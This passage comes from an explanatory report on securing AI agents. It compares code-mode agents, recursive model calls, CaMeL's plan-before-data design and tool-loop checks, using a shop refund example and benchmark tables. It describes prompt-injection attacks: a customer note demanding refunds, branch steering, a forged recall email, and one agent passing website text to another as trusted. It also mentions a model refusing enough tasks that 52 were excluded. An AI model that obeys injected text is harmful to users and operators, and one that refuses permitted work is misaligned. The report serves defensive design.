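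Refusals also cause more trouble in a script than in a loop. Suppose the check refuses the 23rd refund and the script stops with an error. The model then has to work out that 22 buyers have their money and 18 don't. If it reruns the whole script, the service receives the first 22 requests again and has to detect the duplicates.

Code mode also loses the model's judgement about individual orders, which no check on the refund function can restore. In the single loop, the model reads every order before it requests the refund, so it may detect that one buyer has already received a new kettle. In code mode, the script reads the orders and checks only for the cases the model included when writing it. A script can recover some of this judgement by calling a model itself.

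### Model calls from model-written code

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) studies agents that write code containing model calls. The goal was to let models handle inputs far longer than fit into one prompt.

1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the input is and shows it a short piece from the beginning.
2. The model writes code to search the variable or cut it into parts. The code can use a function, `llm_query`, that makes a model call.
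3. The harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it printed. The model then writes more code.
4. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

Because `llm_query` can be inside a loop, one line of code may make thousands of model calls. If the shop asked such an agent to find duplicate claims among 200 complaints by comparing every pair, it would make 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 calls.

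The experiments included a version of the design without `llm_query`, which helps show how much these extra calls contribute. GPT-5 wrote the code, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls made from it.

| Design | Questions about a large program | Questions about 1,000 documents | Totals over a long list | Pairs in a long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
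| GPT-5 with repeated summaries of the input | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, without model calls from the code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code, with model calls from the code | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Storing the input as a variable and letting the model write code accounts for most of the improvement on the first two tasks. A team that banned model calls from the code would lose only about three or four points there. On the two list tasks it would lose 20 and 14 points, because the agent has to judge the meaning of nearly every line. These tasks have only 50 and 20 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

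The result also depends on the model. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, scored 66.0 on questions about a large program when its code could not call a model and 56.0 when it could. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder's code contained many more syntax errors than GPT-5's, and that these errors hurt its performance most when model calls could start further calls.

The average cost was similar to that of other designs, but it varied widely between runs. In one configuration with two levels of calls, the list-totals task cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Qwen3-Coder initially made thousands of calls on basic tasks, until the researchers added a line to its prompt warning it not to make too many. The researchers describe guardrails for this kind of agent as "highly underexplored".

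All the calls pass through `llm_query`, so a developer can record all 19,900 comparisons fairly easily by adding logging to that one function. The function could also limit each run to 500 calls, but a run that needed 19,900 would then fail.

Checking whether the replies are suitable is harder. Weng and colleagues could work out the right checks for each call site because a programmer had chosen what the site was for. `llm_query` has no fixed task. A script may use it to sort complaints by topic in one run and to decide who gets a refund in the next. The harness could require the script to state a purpose with each call, as the shop's shared client does, but the model would write that statement too, and it might be wrong.

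### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, takes the opposite approach and restricts the agent so that its possible actions are known in advance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's three parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

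The plan is a Python program, so CaMeL resembles code mode with a check on each inner call. The important difference is that the model writing the program never reads the tools' results. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund order 4471 if the delivery notes mention damage.

```
order = read_order(4471)
damaged = ask_quarantined("Do the notes mention damage?", order.notes)
if damaged:
    issue_refund(4471, order.price)
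```

If a customer writes in the notes that the shop must refund all her orders, the quarantined model may read this but can't add another refund to the program. The most it can do is answer "yes" when there was no damage. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this kind of attack branch steering, because the attacker chooses among the paths the plan already contains.

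An observer can therefore read a list of every possible tool call before the run starts, but the agent can no longer change its plan during the run. If the order record shows that a replacement is already on its way, an ordinary agent can investigate before paying, but the program above will pay because it has no step for that case.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary tasks in multi-agent systems in which every agent ran CaMeL. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and their own divided version of AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

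| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | Divided AgentDojo, no CaMeL | Divided AgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the restriction affects more capable models less. The AgentDojo results fit this fairly well, though the Fable 5 figures leave out 52 tasks because of the model's refusals. But on AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 lost 21.4 points, more than the older GPT-4.1 did, so capability can explain only part of the difference.

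Most of the failures happened because a program couldn't respond to something that appeared only during the run. In others, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar. For example, a main program might ask for October's faulty orders, receive September's, and refund them because it has no step that compares the dates. Someone who read the program before the run would find nothing wrong with it.

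CaMeL made some models much more secure. On the divided AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL lowered its score by 13 points without preventing any attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt to their target have broken every leading model tested in a large public competition.

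In the few attacks that still worked, one agent copied text from a website into its instructions to another agent, which treated the text as trusted and wrote a plan that followed it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attack succeeded with this change, but average success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

### Plans for unpredictable screens

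Planning ahead is harder still when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because it can't predict what the screen will show. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write many alternative branches. Before acting, the program uses a quarantined model to identify what is on the screen, then chooses a branch based on the result.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and improved some smaller open models by up to 19%. The researchers had written advice on common situations, such as cookie notices, into the planner's instructions. That advice may have helped the smaller models more than the ban on looking at the screen hurt them.

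CaMeL plans averaged 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo, compared with 213 lines and 40 branches for computer tasks. Roughly half of the steps in the computer-task plans were alternatives that never ran. Adding branches gives the agent back some of its flexibility, but a person asked to approve such a long plan would struggle to follow all the paths. A program can still check it against fixed rules.

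### Keeping the loop and checking the actions

Some later designs still let the model choose each step after reading the last result, and enforce their rules when it calls a tool. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own design of this kind with CaMeL on AgentDojo.

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | 59 of 97 | 356 of 629 |
| CaMeL | 29 of 97 | 195 of 629 |

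No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and a few succeeded against SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their test system, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, the result is far from the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also puts its checks inside AgentDojo's tool loop and reports an "interactive cost" of 8.6 percentage points, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two papers used different models and set-ups, so their figures don't show which design is better. They do suggest that a team can enforce rules on an agent's actions with a smaller loss of task performance than a fixed plan causes.

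### Recording a run and predicting it

The designs lose capability for different reasons, but none of them loses it because calls are recorded. Logging the 19,900 calls of a recursive agent doesn't change any of its answers. A correct check on each refund adds delay and an occasional false alarm, but otherwise doesn't prevent the agent from doing anything it is allowed to do. CaMeL loses capability mainly because it fixes the plan before the agent has read the data. The evidence therefore supports a tradeoff between capability and knowing in advance what an agent will do, but not a general tradeoff between capability and observability.

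Better engineering can reduce several of the losses.

| What is missing | What restores it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the tool calls inside a script | Logging in the service that carries them out | Work that the script does without calling a tool |
| A decision on each refund | A check in the same service | The reviewer can't know the amounts before the script runs |
| A limit on the number of model calls | A budget in `llm_query` | The right budget differs from task to task |
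| The format of tool results, which a planner needs before it can write code | Fuller tool descriptions | The contents of those results |

The fourth row comes from CaMeL. Its planner can't look at a tool's result, so it has to know the result's format beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to all the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well. This has to be done only once for each set of tools, but a team that skipped it would measure the effects of poor documentation and attribute them to the security design.

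The shop can also limit what a script may do instead of trying to predict its results. The employee could approve at most 40 refunds, only for the orders on the list and for no more than £1,600 in total. The service that makes the payments would enforce these limits whatever code the model wrote. The agent would remain free to decide how to do the work, and the shop would know the most it could lose. The employee still wouldn't know whether each of the 40 buyers was owed a refund.

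Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Foerster and colleagues point out that designs like CaMeL have trouble when the necessary steps are in untrusted data. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to follow the recall instructions in an email from the kettle's manufacturer. The assistant can't plan the steps without reading the email, but if it obeys what it reads, a forged email could control it. A stronger planner wouldn't solve this, because the request doesn't contain the steps.

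The purpose of a model call can be equally unpredictable. In the recursive version of the kettle refunds, the script calls a model 40 times to determine whether a buyer has already had a replacement. When the employee approves the script, it hasn't yet fetched the order records it will use to build the prompts. The shop can read all 40 prompts and replies afterwards, and it can hold each payment for a check. Even a complete record of the text may leave out part of what led the model to its answer.
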